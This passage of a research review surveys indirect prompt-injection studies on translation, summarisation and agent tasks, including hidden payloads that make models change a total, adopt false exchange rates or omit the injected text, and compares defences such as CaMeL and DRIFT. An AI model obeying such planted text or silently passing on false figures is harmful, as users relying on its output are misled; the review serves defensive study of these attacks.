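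Vo and colleagues also tested planted text that contained no instruction and only repeated the search query in one of the eight languages. Error rates then varied less by language, from 25% to 31% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 30% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. Language seems to matter less when the model only has to recognise what the text is about. An attacker who wants a false total could also plant a misleading statement, such as a supposed correction, instead of a command. The results for commands may then not predict well which language would work.

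An earlier test produced mixed results on an older model, Gemini 2.0. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) mainly concerns instructions hidden in emails and calendar entries that are meant to make the model send out private data, such as a passport number. In an appendix, the researchers translated English attack texts into German, Spanish, French and Chinese, again changing only the payload's language. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of the texts, but some that had been weak in English became stronger. The researchers note that this was not a systematic study.

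Part of the fall may come from the rewording itself rather than from how well Gemini handles other languages. Most of the attacks in the paper came from automated searches that tried many English wordings and kept the most successful. Text tuned this way can lose its advantage under almost any rewording, including translation.

The gains from translation are also ambiguous. In another experiment, the researchers randomly changed a weak English attack text by dropping vowels and switching between capitals and small letters, keeping the best version at each step. After 100 steps, its success rate on new prompts had risen from 4% to 32%. A weak attack text that works better in Chinese may therefore do so because its form changed, rather than because of a gap in the model's Chinese training. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare each translation with several English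 paraphrases of the same text.

### Changing the document or the whole prompt

The multilingual test in *Hidden in Memory* varied only the document's language. The payload was always in English and tried to make an assistant store a false fact about its user. Half of the 20 languages, including Amharic and Burmese, have little training text, but the model never had to follow a command in any of them. The test is too small to rank the languages, because a single document shifts a language's success rate by ten points.

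Even when the documents were all in English, the study's results varied with the model, the attack's goal and the assistant's set-up. In assistants that write their own memories, the strongest attack stored false preferences or beliefs in 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 64.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the false memory was meant to change how the assistant used its tools, the rates fell to 91.5% and 6.5%. GPT-5.5 also became more resistant when the researchers ran it in a set-up modelled on Anthropic's or Google's assistant.

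The payload's position also had a large effect. In a separate test with a defence that marked the document as untrusted, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 stored a false preference or belief in 53% to 61% of attempts when the payload was inside the document, but in 6% or less when it was at the very beginning or end. If an experiment changes both the payload's language and its position, researchers could easily mistake one effect for the other.

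Madhusudhanan (2026), in *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish*, changed the language of the whole prompt, so the study doesn't test what happens when the request and the payload are in different languages. Tanglish is a mixture of Tamil and English, usually written in Latin letters. The study uses eight invented scenarios and one model, Sarvam-105B, from an Indian developer.

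The attack succeeded in 5 of 16 runs in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish. Madhusudhanan states that these counts support no comparison between the languages, so the low figure for Tamil is not evidence of safety. Even if every run were independent, a gap as large as the one between English and Tamil would arise by chance about one time in six. The runs were not independent, because each scenario appeared twice in every language, once with visible reasoning and once without.

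The study also shows how small samples can mislead. In the first four scenarios, the attack succeeded less often when the model reasoned before answering (1 of 11 runs) than when it did not (5 of 12). In the next four, it succeeded slightly more often with reasoning (3 of 12) than without (2 of 12).

Its most useful evidence on language comes from the reasoning the model displayed. In all 20 runs with readable reasoning, the model detected the planted instruction, and in 19 it identified the text as untrusted. It obeyed in three of the 20, including two in which it had identified the text as untrusted. This model usually understood the instruction and rejected it, so poor comprehension doesn't explain why most of the attacks on it failed.

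### Why no general ranking of languages follows

The strongest evidence that a language mismatch protects the model comes from XIH-Bench, which compares same-language and cross-language conflicts with the same content. The mismatch helps in every language pair. For conflicts between a user and a tool, the benefit is about six points, which is useful but far too small to rely on. A mismatch gave little protection in the ICML study, where a Japanese payload in an English paper still succeeded almost every time.

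The ranking of languages changes from model to model. In XIH-Bench, Hindi payloads were the easiest to override for six of the 13 models and the hardest for GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano. For GPT-5-nano, compliance was 12 points lower with a Hindi payload than with one in any other language. Arabic had almost no effect on Llama 3's scores but strongly affected Qwen3-32B's relevance ratings. The two models were given different tasks, so it is unclear whether the model or the task made the difference.

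The ranking of languages can change with the task even when the models stay the same. In Moon and colleagues' results for six representative models, English payloads were the hardest to override in the format and Korean translation tasks, Chinese payloads in the access-control task, and German payloads in the persona task. English ranks first on average across the four tasks, but the maker of an access-control system couldn't use that average to work out which language to worry about most.

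The weak results for Swahili and Irish are a poor reason to treat rarer languages as safe. As models improve in these languages, they may become more likely to follow injected instructions before they get better at resisting them. An attacker can also try several languages on a public translation tool and use the one that works best, so the average success rate across languages understates the risk from a prepared attacker.

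None of these studies reproduces the case of the Japanese quotation, where the document is in Japanese, the request is in English and the payload is in a third language. XIH-Bench does not include Japanese, and the ICML study puts a Japanese payload in an English document, which is the reverse of the buyer's problem. The Korean task in XIH-Bench involves translation, but the planted instruction is to answer a question instead of translating. An instruction to change one number is closer to the plausible errors that Gong and colleagues found models resist less well.

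## How translation systems respond to instructions in the source text

Translation differs from most tasks because there is a correct way to handle an instruction in the document. The system should translate it like every other sentence and do nothing more about it. A summary, by contrast, can omit the instruction, and an agent may have permission to carry it out.

### What can happen to a harmless instruction

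Suppose a Japanese hotel form gives a guest's name, Yuki Tanaka, and then asks guests to write names in capital letters. A model translating the form into English could produce any of four results.

| What the model does with the request | English version |
| --- | --- |
| Translates it | Name: Yuki Tanaka. Please write names in capital letters. |
| Obeys it and leaves it out | Name: YUKI TANAKA. |
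| Obeys it and translates it | Name: YUKI TANAKA. Please write names in capital letters. |
| Leaves it out without obeying | Name: Yuki Tanaka. |

A faithful translation renders an instruction in the source text as ordinary text, without following it. In a successful attack, the model usually follows the instruction and leaves it out of the translation, because a model that interprets a sentence as a command is unlikely to translate it as well.

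A faithful translation of the Japanese quotation would show the buyer the injected instruction, even if it was in white type in the original. The attacker therefore needs the model to change the total and leave the instruction out of the English version.

A missing passage is a sign of tampering because the buyer asked for the whole document, so every part of the source should have a counterpart in the translation. Software can divide the extracted text into blocks and match each one with a block of English, which lets the buyer see that one is missing without reading Japanese. The comparison has to start from the extracted text, because a translation that omits a hidden payload would still match the visible page.

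Models also omit passages for innocent reasons. They merge short sentences, drop page footers, and may leave out a payload they detect, as a safeguard for the reader. In that last case, the gap still gives the buyer evidence that the file contained something odd. A translation with no gaps can be wrong too, because a model that follows the payload may also translate it or replace it with a harmless sentence.

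### Systems trained only to translate

Developers train a dedicated translation system on sentences paired with their translations. Questions are paired with translated questions and commands with translated commands, so the system never learns to answer the questions or carry out the commands. A general language model has learned to do both, and only its prompt specifies that it should translate the text instead.

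In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) translated 817 English questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, into German, French, Romanian and Russian. They used mBART-50, a dedicated translation system, because it has no tendency to answer questions, and they removed its bad translations by hand. For the attack, they put a sentence before each question, in the same language, telling the system to answer the question instead of translating it.

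Sun and Miceli-Barone tested six families of models, including GPT-3 and Llama 2, and found that BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, was misleading. BLEU scores a translation by how many words and word sequences it shares with a reference translation. One question to be translated was about which films Australia still bans for being offensive. A good translation scored 23, while an answer saying that Australia bans none scored 39 because it shared more wording with the reference. So they counted how many outputs ended with a question mark, as every correct translation would.

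| Direction | Question mark, no attack | Question mark, attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% |

Models more often stopped translating when the source was English, even without an attack. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question is more distracting in the language a model knows best. The averages are not directly comparable, because two of the six model families translated only from English. The question mark can also be a misleading measure, because Llama 2, without a sample translation in the prompt, often repeated the English question instead of translating it and still scored well.

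Larger models were sometimes more easily diverted from translating by instructions in the source text. When GPT-3 and its instruction-trained version translated from English into German or French, resistance to these instructions was highest in the mid-sized models and fell sharply in the largest. Resistance rose again in two later OpenAI models of that size. For Llama 2, one sample translation in the prompt was enough to prevent the decline in larger models.

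### Five attack formats at WMT 2024

Later the same year, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) extended the experiment to the systems in WMT 2024, the annual comparison of machine translation systems. It again used the TruthfulQA questions, and tested five attacks meant to make each system answer them. The first and simplest was the direct instruction from the earlier study. The second added what looked like a finished translation followed by a new task, so that the system might treat its original task as complete. The third also included an example question with its answer. The last two put the second and third attacks into JSON, a format that programs use to label data, in case a system treated the attacker's labels as its own.

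The researchers kept BLEU and the question-mark check. They also checked whether each output was in the right language and whether it was closer to the correct translation or to a known answer. Finally, they asked GPT-4o mini to judge whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else.

| Type of system | Question mark, no attack | Question mark, direct instruction | Judged an answer, direct instruction | Judged an answer, fake finished translation |
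| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General language models | 98% | 62% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models trained further on translation | 98% | 95% | 26% | 31% |
| Commercial online services | 100% | 94% | 14% | 32% |
| Other translation systems | 78% | 72% | 22% | 30% |

Without an attack, the nine general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, translated about as well as the specialised ones, but the direct instruction diverted them far more often. The organisers had given each general model four sample translations, so samples in the prompt don't reliably prevent the problem. The systems in the last row did poorly even on clean text, which partly explains their low scores under attack.

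The judge probably overcounted answers, since it labelled 6% to 7% of outputs as answers even without an attack. With the fake finished translation, it labelled 32% of the online services' outputs as answers, although 92% of them ended with a question mark. The advantage of specialised systems over general models is clear for the direct instruction, where both measures agree, and much less certain for the fake finished translation.

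The judge classified about 27% of outputs as neither a translation nor an answer when the fake finished translation was in JSON, and 26% when the same attack was in plain text. These figures don't support Miceli-Barone and Sun's conclusion that the JSON attacks confused systems into producing such text.

For two of the language pairs, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, the researchers compared payloads in English with payloads in the source language. The general models gave answers 12 to 24 percentage points less often when the payload was in English, the reverse of what the researchers expected and of what most tests outside translation have found. Models trained further on translation gave answers slightly more often when the payload was in English.

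The online services had the largest overall loss in English, mainly because their output was in the wrong language. With every attack except the direct instruction, the share of output in the right language was 30 to 65 points lower, while the share of answers rose by nine points at most. A system set to translate Czech into Ukrainian may well leave English text unchanged. Whenever the payload was in English, the question was too, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the payload's language.

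Further training on translation may make a model less responsive to all instructions, including its user's. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) compared how models translated informal online text with and without guidelines in the prompt. The guidelines hardly changed the translations produced by Tower-7B, a model specialised in translation. They made those of the general model Llama 3.1 8B worse, and it refused up to 8% of requests in two of the text collections, probably because the guidelines told it to keep the swearing. A model like Tower might resist instructions planted in the source text but also ignore a user's request to leave the figures unchanged.

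### Text that looks like a task

A model can respond to a text instead of translating it, even when the text is not an attack. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave six models texts that were themselves questions or requests, such as a maths problem to translate into Portuguese. The prompt labelled the instruction and the text separately. GPT-4o classified each output as a translation of the text or a response to it. The table gives the share of correct translations for four of the models.

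| Text to translate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problem | 87% | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| Request to write code | 79% | 77% | 82% | 81% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning question | 40% | 72% | 70% | 89% |
| Multiple-choice question about a social bias | 8% | 26% | 44% | 48% |
| Passage followed by a question about it | 41% | 7% | 9% | 0% |

The outputs behind the low scores in the last row were also short. The passages averaged about 740 tokens, but most outputs had fewer than 200 because the models answered the question and left out the passage. Comparing the lengths of source and translation is a simple way to catch this kind of failure, but it would miss a single line dropped from a price quotation.

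GPT-4o translated 31% of passages correctly when they averaged 362 tokens, but only 2% when they averaged about 3,000. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the instruction at the start becomes harder to follow as it gets further from the question at the end.

Telling Llama 3.1 70B to treat any instruction or question in the text as text raised the share of correct translations from 70% to 75% for reasoning questions and from 92% to 96% for maths problems, but didn't change it for code requests or bias questions. For passages with a question, the share was still only 13%. Putting the translation instruction after the text instead of before it lowered the share for code requests from 82% to 8%.

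Moon and colleagues used such a warning themselves when they had a model translate part of XIH-Bench. They told it to treat the source strictly as plain text and to follow no instructions inside it. This is sensible, but Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that it can't replace checking the output.

The models in these experiments are now old, but Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a related problem. They placed three harmless notes in each text, such as an editor's comment or a leftover formatting request, and asked the model to translate the text or do one of 12 other tasks. The model passed only if it did the task properly, kept the format and ignored all three notes.

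The leading commercial models generally did better than the others, but none was fully reliable. When the Qwen3 models answered without reasoning first, the smallest passed 66% of the time and the largest 38%. In at least one recent family, then, larger models are still easier to distract, as they sometimes were in 2024. Reasoning made the small and medium models of conventional design worse, but it helped the three Qwen3 models that activate only part of their network for each token, including the largest. These scores combine 13 tasks, so they don't give a failure rate for translation.

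To look for an explanation, Su and colleagues compared how surprising correct and distracted outputs were to each model. The distracted outputs were 2.24 times as surprising as the correct ones for the smallest Qwen3 model, but only 1.30 times for a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They conclude that models increasingly treat stray notes as plausible instructions as they get larger. However, the distracted outputs all came from the largest Qwen3 model, so they may have been less surprising to the larger models partly because those models write in a similar way.

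Training can recover some of the loss. Su and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for completing tasks without following the notes. Its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the request and the text came in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the request was in the operator's instructions.

### Google Translate in early 2026

The problem reached Google Translate when Google began using Gemini, its family of large language models, in the service. Yao (2025) announced the change on 12 December in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*. It applied first to users in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 other languages.

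By early February, a Tumblr user called Argumate had posted screenshots of Google Translate answering questions. The user typed a question in Chinese and added an English instruction on the next line. Google Translate sometimes translated the question and gave an answer in place of the instruction. Phonandroid's *Google Traduction se met curieusement à discuter avec les utilisateurs* describes the same pattern in a screenshot posted on X on 6 February.

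This resembles an altered quotation more closely than the failures at WMT do, because the system kept translating but replaced the instruction with something that was not in the source. When the trick failed, the English instruction usually stayed in the output, where the user could see it.

*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026) describes a more systematic test, run on 7 February from a desktop browser through a connection in Chicago. All but one of Argumate's examples worked, though Google Translate answered a question about consciousness only about half the time. The trick worked from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. It also failed when the instruction was on the same line as the question and when the tester reworded it.

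The service also translated instructions in French, German and Japanese instead of following them. English may have worked because the model follows instructions in English more readily, or because English was the output language. An instruction already in the output language needs no translation, so the model may be less likely to treat it as part of the source. A tester could separate these explanations by translating from Chinese into German and comparing instructions in German with instructions in English.

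Some other users could reproduce the behaviour on a desktop computer but not on a phone, one had to switch on automatic language detection, and by 10 February one could not reproduce it at all. According to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), the behaviour appeared only in the new "Advanced" mode, and users could avoid it by switching back to "Classic". Haines, who had no access to the Advanced mode, got a normal translation of a Japanese request in *Google Translate PWNED*.

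Google had not commented when Android Authority published its article on 9 February, and it does not appear to have announced a fix since. The failed attempts may have occurred because Google quietly changed something, or only because different users received different versions of the service. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* notes that Google has not said which model the service uses. When asked, the service identified itself as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but models' statements about their own identity are unreliable.

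In all these cases, the users typed the instructions themselves, so the injections were direct. The tester did not try translating documents or websites. The results therefore show that a major translation service could follow an instruction in its source text, but not how often it would follow one in a supplier's PDF.

### Abandoning a translation and changing one figure

These tests measure whether a system abandons its task, follows a stray request or adds an answer, not how often an attacker can change one figure in an otherwise faithful translation. Most of their metrics would not detect such a change. If 1989 became 1998 in a translated question, the output would still end with a question mark, be in the right language and resemble the correct translation more than an answer to the question.

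Injected instructions may alter figures less often than they make a model abandon the translation. A model that answers a question instead of translating it is doing what it does in most conversations, but to falsify a total it has to keep translating, find the right number and replace only that one. A system trained only on translation will probably copy the figure, although odd input sometimes makes it produce nonsense.

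Injections that change numbers could succeed more often than those that order the model to stop translating. Such an order openly contradicts the user's request, and a model can learn to reject it. A planted correction to a total leaves the request in place and may look like information that a careful translator should use. A model that always refuses to answer questions in the source text could still accept the correction.

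*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) offers some evidence for this second possibility. It tested whether nine models would change their translation of a word when the prompt gave that word an unusual definition. Models adopted the supplied meaning more often when the sentence supported it. Two Qwen models adopted it almost every time, even when the prompt told them to ignore the definition. GPT-5.5 followed that instruction more consistently.

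Extra text can change one item in a translation without affecting the rest. But the definitions came with the translation request, so they seemed more authoritative than a line in a supplier's document would. 700万円 also has only one value, unlike a word with several legitimate meanings.

A direct test would give each system the same documents with and without a payload and compare the targeted figure in each output with the original. The clean version is necessary because models also make ordinary mistakes with numbers, which would otherwise count as successful attacks. The test should also record whether the payload appears in the translation, since readers can catch a false total much more easily when they can see the instruction that asked for it.

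## How an injected text changes a figure in a summary or an agent's action

A summary is harder to check than a translation because it leaves out most of the original and, if a document gives two totals, should report the one that applies. An agent acts on the figure, for example by paying an invoice. In both cases the model has to decide which number is right, and an attacker can influence that decision without changing the task.

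### Three routes to a false figure

An attacker who wants ¥9,000,000 in a summary of the Japanese quotation could plant a command, a false update or a false rule.

| Planted text | What it tells the model | Honest text that resembles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command | To report the total as nine million | Almost none, since suppliers rarely write to software |
| False update | That a new total of nine million has replaced the one shown | A note about a revised price |
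| False rule | That the total leaves out ¥2,000,000 in charges | A note about tax, delivery or units |

A command stands out because it addresses the software and has nothing to do with the goods. False updates and false rules look like ordinary business text, because suppliers do revise their prices, quote totals before tax and state amounts in thousands. The model is supposed to use such notes, and a summary that ignored them would be wrong.

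A genuine revision and a forged one can have the same wording, and the model often can't tell from the text who wrote the note or whether it is true. A false rule doesn't have to mention the false total. The model reads the correct ¥7,000,000, adds the invented charges and gets ¥9,000,000, so a filter that looked for a second total in the document would find none.

### A false amount in ten email summaries

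*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney, August 2026) describes a test by the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built an Outlook add-in that sent an email's headers and body to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with a simple request for a summary. He prepared two emails that looked almost identical to the recipient. One also contained a hidden notice that falsely described the visible message as a superseded draft, supplied different details and told the summariser not to mention the notice or the draft.

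The recipient of the injected email saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009. Before the test, Gibney decided what to count, then ran each email ten times.

| Content of the summary | Clean email | Injected email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False amount of EUR 46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Person named in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
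| Deadline in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the injected summaries mentioned a notice, a draft or any conflict between two sets of details, so someone who read only the summary had no reason to doubt it. The recipient would have seen the error on opening the email, which gave the correct amount in a language they could read, whereas the buyer of the Japanese goods can't read the original to check.

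Gibney acknowledges that he tested one message on one model without any of the usual safeguards, a setup he calls the most vulnerable way to build such a tool. He also set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to 0, so his ten runs were close to ten copies of the same run. Their perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how often a different email would succeed. He did not test the hiding and the instruction separately. Without the command to keep quiet, the false update might still have worked, or it might have led the model to report both amounts.

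### Six false beliefs about one refund

Comparing different kinds of planted text requires keeping everything else the same, as Zhang and colleagues did in their task-tampering benchmark, which Amazon published in November 2026. It contains 90 cases in three simulated settings: a company's internal assistant, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. In each case, the user's request specifies which record or procedure settles a certain point, and an outsider controls other text that the agent has to read. All the planted texts for a case aim at the same harmful result, but each promotes a different false belief.

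In the refund dispute, the dishonest buyer wants $1,074.99, $175 more than the authorised $899.99. The table shows six ways to justify the higher amount. The percentages are average attack success rates for each kind of belief across the whole benchmark, first without a defence and then with one that tries to detect and remove planted instructions before the agent acts on them.

| False belief about | Claim in the refund case | No defence | With removal |
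| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | The agent should refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds a $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will make the bank reverse the payment | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | The system cannot process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a value | The $899.99 shown excludes a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
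| The current facts | The authorised refund is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The attacks, including those that combined several of these claims, had an average success rate of 17.0% without a defence. The rate ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, with Claude Sonnet 4, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 in between.

The removal filter cut the success rate of attacks on the goal by more than four-fifths, but it cut the success rate of attacks on the meaning of a value by less than a quarter. Claims about the meaning of a value work like the false rule in the quotation, and claims about the current facts work like the false update. Both do well because the filter misses them, not because they are especially persuasive. Without a defence, misstating the meaning of a value was the least successful of the six approaches. In a closer analysis of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the filter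 completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the goal but only 26% to 34% of those on values or facts, and the attacks that got through worked about as often as they did without a defence.

The gap could have come from the attacks' wording, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote them to be harder to detect. Attacks on the goal were still among the easiest to catch. The researchers also tested six other defences.

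| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Marking outside text (Spotlighting) | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request (Sandwich) | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Removing planted instructions (DRIFT isolation) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Removal plus a check against a plan (full DRIFT) | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Rules for each tool (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
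| Requiring evidence for each action (ARGUS) | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Tracking where values came from (CaMeL) | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent and the full version of DRIFT check which tools the agent uses and what values it passes to them. These checks barely help against an inflated refund, because the agent uses the expected tool and has to look up the amount while it works. The two defences blocked between 0% and 9.7% of the harmful actions that GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted, depending on the model.

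Marking outside text can make an attack more likely to succeed. GLM-5 accepted false claims about the meaning of a value in 7.1% of runs without a defence and 18.6% with Spotlighting. The agent still has to take some facts from the document, and the marker shows where the document begins and ends but not which facts are reliable.

CaMeL was by far the strictest defence. It records the source of each value in provenance labels kept outside the model, and requires an amount or a recipient to come from a trusted source. Only 1.3% of attacks succeeded, but agents completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. The attack rate may be low partly because agents left so many tasks unfinished. For example, an attack that inflates a refund fails if the agent never issues the refund.

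These results don't show how often attacks alter numbers. In 52 of the 90 cases the attack changes a specific field, which may be an amount or something else, such as an access level. In the rest it changes free text, such as an email. Every request in the benchmark also states which source is authoritative, which makes the task easier for the model. A buyer asking for a summary of a quotation probably wouldn't add that only the supplier's own table determines the total.

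### False values in official and industrial documents

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) built an assistant that summarises and checks applications for three real aid schemes. The simulated attacker could add text to an application or its attachments, but the official form fields kept their true values. An attack on the summary counted as successful if, for example, the assistant reported a low income from an attachment instead of the higher income on the form.

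The researchers tried six kinds of attack on four smaller models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Mistral. The table shows the success rates for three of the six.

| Defence | Sending the file to the wrong place | Inserting false payment or contact details | Falsifying the summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38% | 26% | 8% |
| Marking every word of outside text | 33% | 13% | 3% |
| Separating instructions from data | 26% | 12% | 6% |
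| Filtering suspicious text | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| All three | 2% | 0% | 5% |

The filter nearly eliminated misrouting but didn't reduce false summaries at all. Most of the successful falsifications supplied a believable figure, such as a different income or length of residence. Planted commands to change the record usually failed, or the summary mentioned the discrepancy. The defences did work against false payment details, which can also be digits, so their success seems to depend more on whether the planted text looks like a command than on whether it contains a number.

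Cisneros-González and colleagues hypothesise that the defences failed because none of them checks which source a value in the summary came from. The evidence is limited. Each percentage is based on 100 attacks, so the summary results range from three successes to eight. The AI judge that scored the results also counted some accurate summaries as falsified, so the true rates are probably lower. The filter was also simple, though a better detector of commands might not catch text that only states a plausible income.

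Across all six kinds of attack, planted text in the free-text part of an application succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for hidden text and metadata. A visible payload in a language the buyer can't read may therefore work better than a hidden one.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, report much higher rates for industrial documents. They asked five models to turn invented source material, including suppliers' quotations and safety data, into standard records. Planted texts that supplied false information were the most successful type in all six tasks, with success rates from 74% for procurement to 97% for maintenance planning. Claude Sonnet accepted the false information in 45% of trials but never followed a command to override its instructions. GPT-4o accepted it in 100% of trials and followed override commands in 30%.

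The contrast between the two types of payload is more credible than the percentages. In half the trials, Watson and colleagues put the payload at the end of the prompt, where it could reasonably pass for a correction from the user. They measured success by searching the output for telltale text, so a warning that quoted the false value might have counted as a success. They also call the Claude model both 4.6 Sonnet and Sonnet 5. The design they describe would produce 4,500 attacked trials, but they report 3,000.

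### False data that appears to come from a trusted source

Agents often read records in which software fills in some fields and outsiders fill in others. In an email, for instance, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the message. In July 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an outsider can write text that imitates the layout of such a record. The model may then treat part of the message as a separate record or as information from the mail service. It can make this mistake because it only infers where one field ends and the next begins, whereas ordinary software follows the format's exact rules.

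Choi and colleagues tested agents running GPT-5.2 against 108 attacks that planted false data, and 49.1% succeeded. Of 935 attacks that planted instructions, 0.2% succeeded. The comparison is uneven because the instructions came from an existing public benchmark that developers could have trained against, whereas the false data was new. Still, it shows that strong resistance to planted instructions doesn't carry over to false data.

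A classifier trained to detect injected instructions caught none of the 108 attacks, and the attack success rate was 50.0%. The strictest version of CaMeL stopped all of them, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. Another defence added a random code to each field's name so that an outsider could no longer imitate the record exactly. It lowered the attack success rate to 28.7%, and agents still completed 83.3% of tasks.

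The attacks that still worked against this defence added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, an agent asked to total a list of transactions added the amounts correctly but included a transaction that had never taken place.

This kind of error would also go undetected by the simplest check on the Japanese quotation, which is to add up the line items. If the attacker added a false item of ¥2,000,000 and the model recalculated the total, the items in the English version would add up to the stated total of ¥9,000,000.

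### Tests in which models resisted

The largest test of resistance to injected text comes from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. For *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded student essays and research papers out of ten. The injected text told the model to give full marks. On average, it raised the scores from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by only 2.6 percentage points, which would rarely affect a grade.

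Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o mini were exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro's scores for the longer papers rose by more than ten points when a long payload appeared at the beginning or in the middle, but not at the end. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gave scores almost 20 points higher on average and was most vulnerable to a long payload at the end. A user who tested only one position could therefore misjudge how vulnerable either model is.

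The models that resisted the planted text usually did not mention it. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials, so the absence of a warning is very weak evidence that a document is clean. The payloads were plain commands that contradicted the grading task, and none resembled a corrected price or a note about units.

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a smaller test from June 2026. The testers published a web page about earbuds that don't exist, with hidden instructions for AI assistants to praise the earbuds and add a code to the answer. According to the server's log, nine of the twelve assistants opened the page. Only Mistral's assistant followed the instructions, and Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about them.

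The same page also claimed, in visible text and without evidence, that the battery wore out after about three months. All eight assistants that answered from the page repeated the claim, four as fact and four with some doubt. This suggests that an unsupported figure can get into an answer much more easily than an instruction can, although it wasn't strictly a successful injection, since the user had asked what the page said. Almost all the assistants had only one run, so the test can't rank them.

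Another experiment compared a command with a false rule in the same task. For ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026), a software developer asked Claude to find the cheapest of three invented cloud hosting offers. The most expensive supplier's spreadsheet contained hidden text with a made-up regulation, inflated prices for both competitors and an instruction to choose that supplier without mentioning the text. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the attempt, pointed out that the inflated prices didn't match the price tables and recommended the cheapest offer.

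The developer then removed all this and listed the supplier's prices in dollars, correctly converted from euros, along with one false exchange rate. The rate made the prices look about a fifth lower than they were. Sonnet 5 recommended the most expensive supplier, and so did the stronger Opus 5, even at its highest reasoning setting. ShiftMag doesn't report how many runs this involved, so the test shows that both models can make this mistake but not how often they do.

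### Why the results differ

Much of the variation in resistance to commands comes from the model. The same payloads that hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5 at Wharton added almost 20 points to GPT-4o mini's scores, and in the municipal study the overall success rate ranged from 1.9% for one model to 15.1% for another. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed every time in Gibney's test, are both small models, but Gibney's payload differed too much from Wharton's for the two results to show whether size was the reason.

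Using a better model seems to help less against believable false values than against commands. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 accepted the false exchange rate, and GPT-5.2 agents accepted nearly half of the false data while rejecting almost every command. Gong and colleagues found the same contrast in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In the municipal study, however, the undefended models followed commands to misroute a file far more often than they accepted false values in a summary. An attacker may still do best with commands against weaker models with no filter, and with false values against stronger or better defended ones.

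The payload also works better when it supplies information the task requires. Exchange rates change daily, so a model can't get the current one from its training data, and using a rate given in the document saves a search. The files in which Sonnet 5 rejected the inflated prices also contained real price tables that contradicted them, whereas nothing in the spreadsheets contradicted the false exchange rate. In the Japanese quotation, the correct total and line items remain in the document, so the model could detect a false update, but they would not conflict with a false rule about extra charges.

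The surrounding software can determine whether a warning reaches the reader. ShiftMag's developer had asked for the results in a fixed format with fields for the prices and the winner, but none for comments. Sonnet 5 usually kept to the format and left out any mention of the exchange rate. Opus 5 usually added a note about it but still named the wrong winner. A program that kept only the expected fields would have discarded that note.

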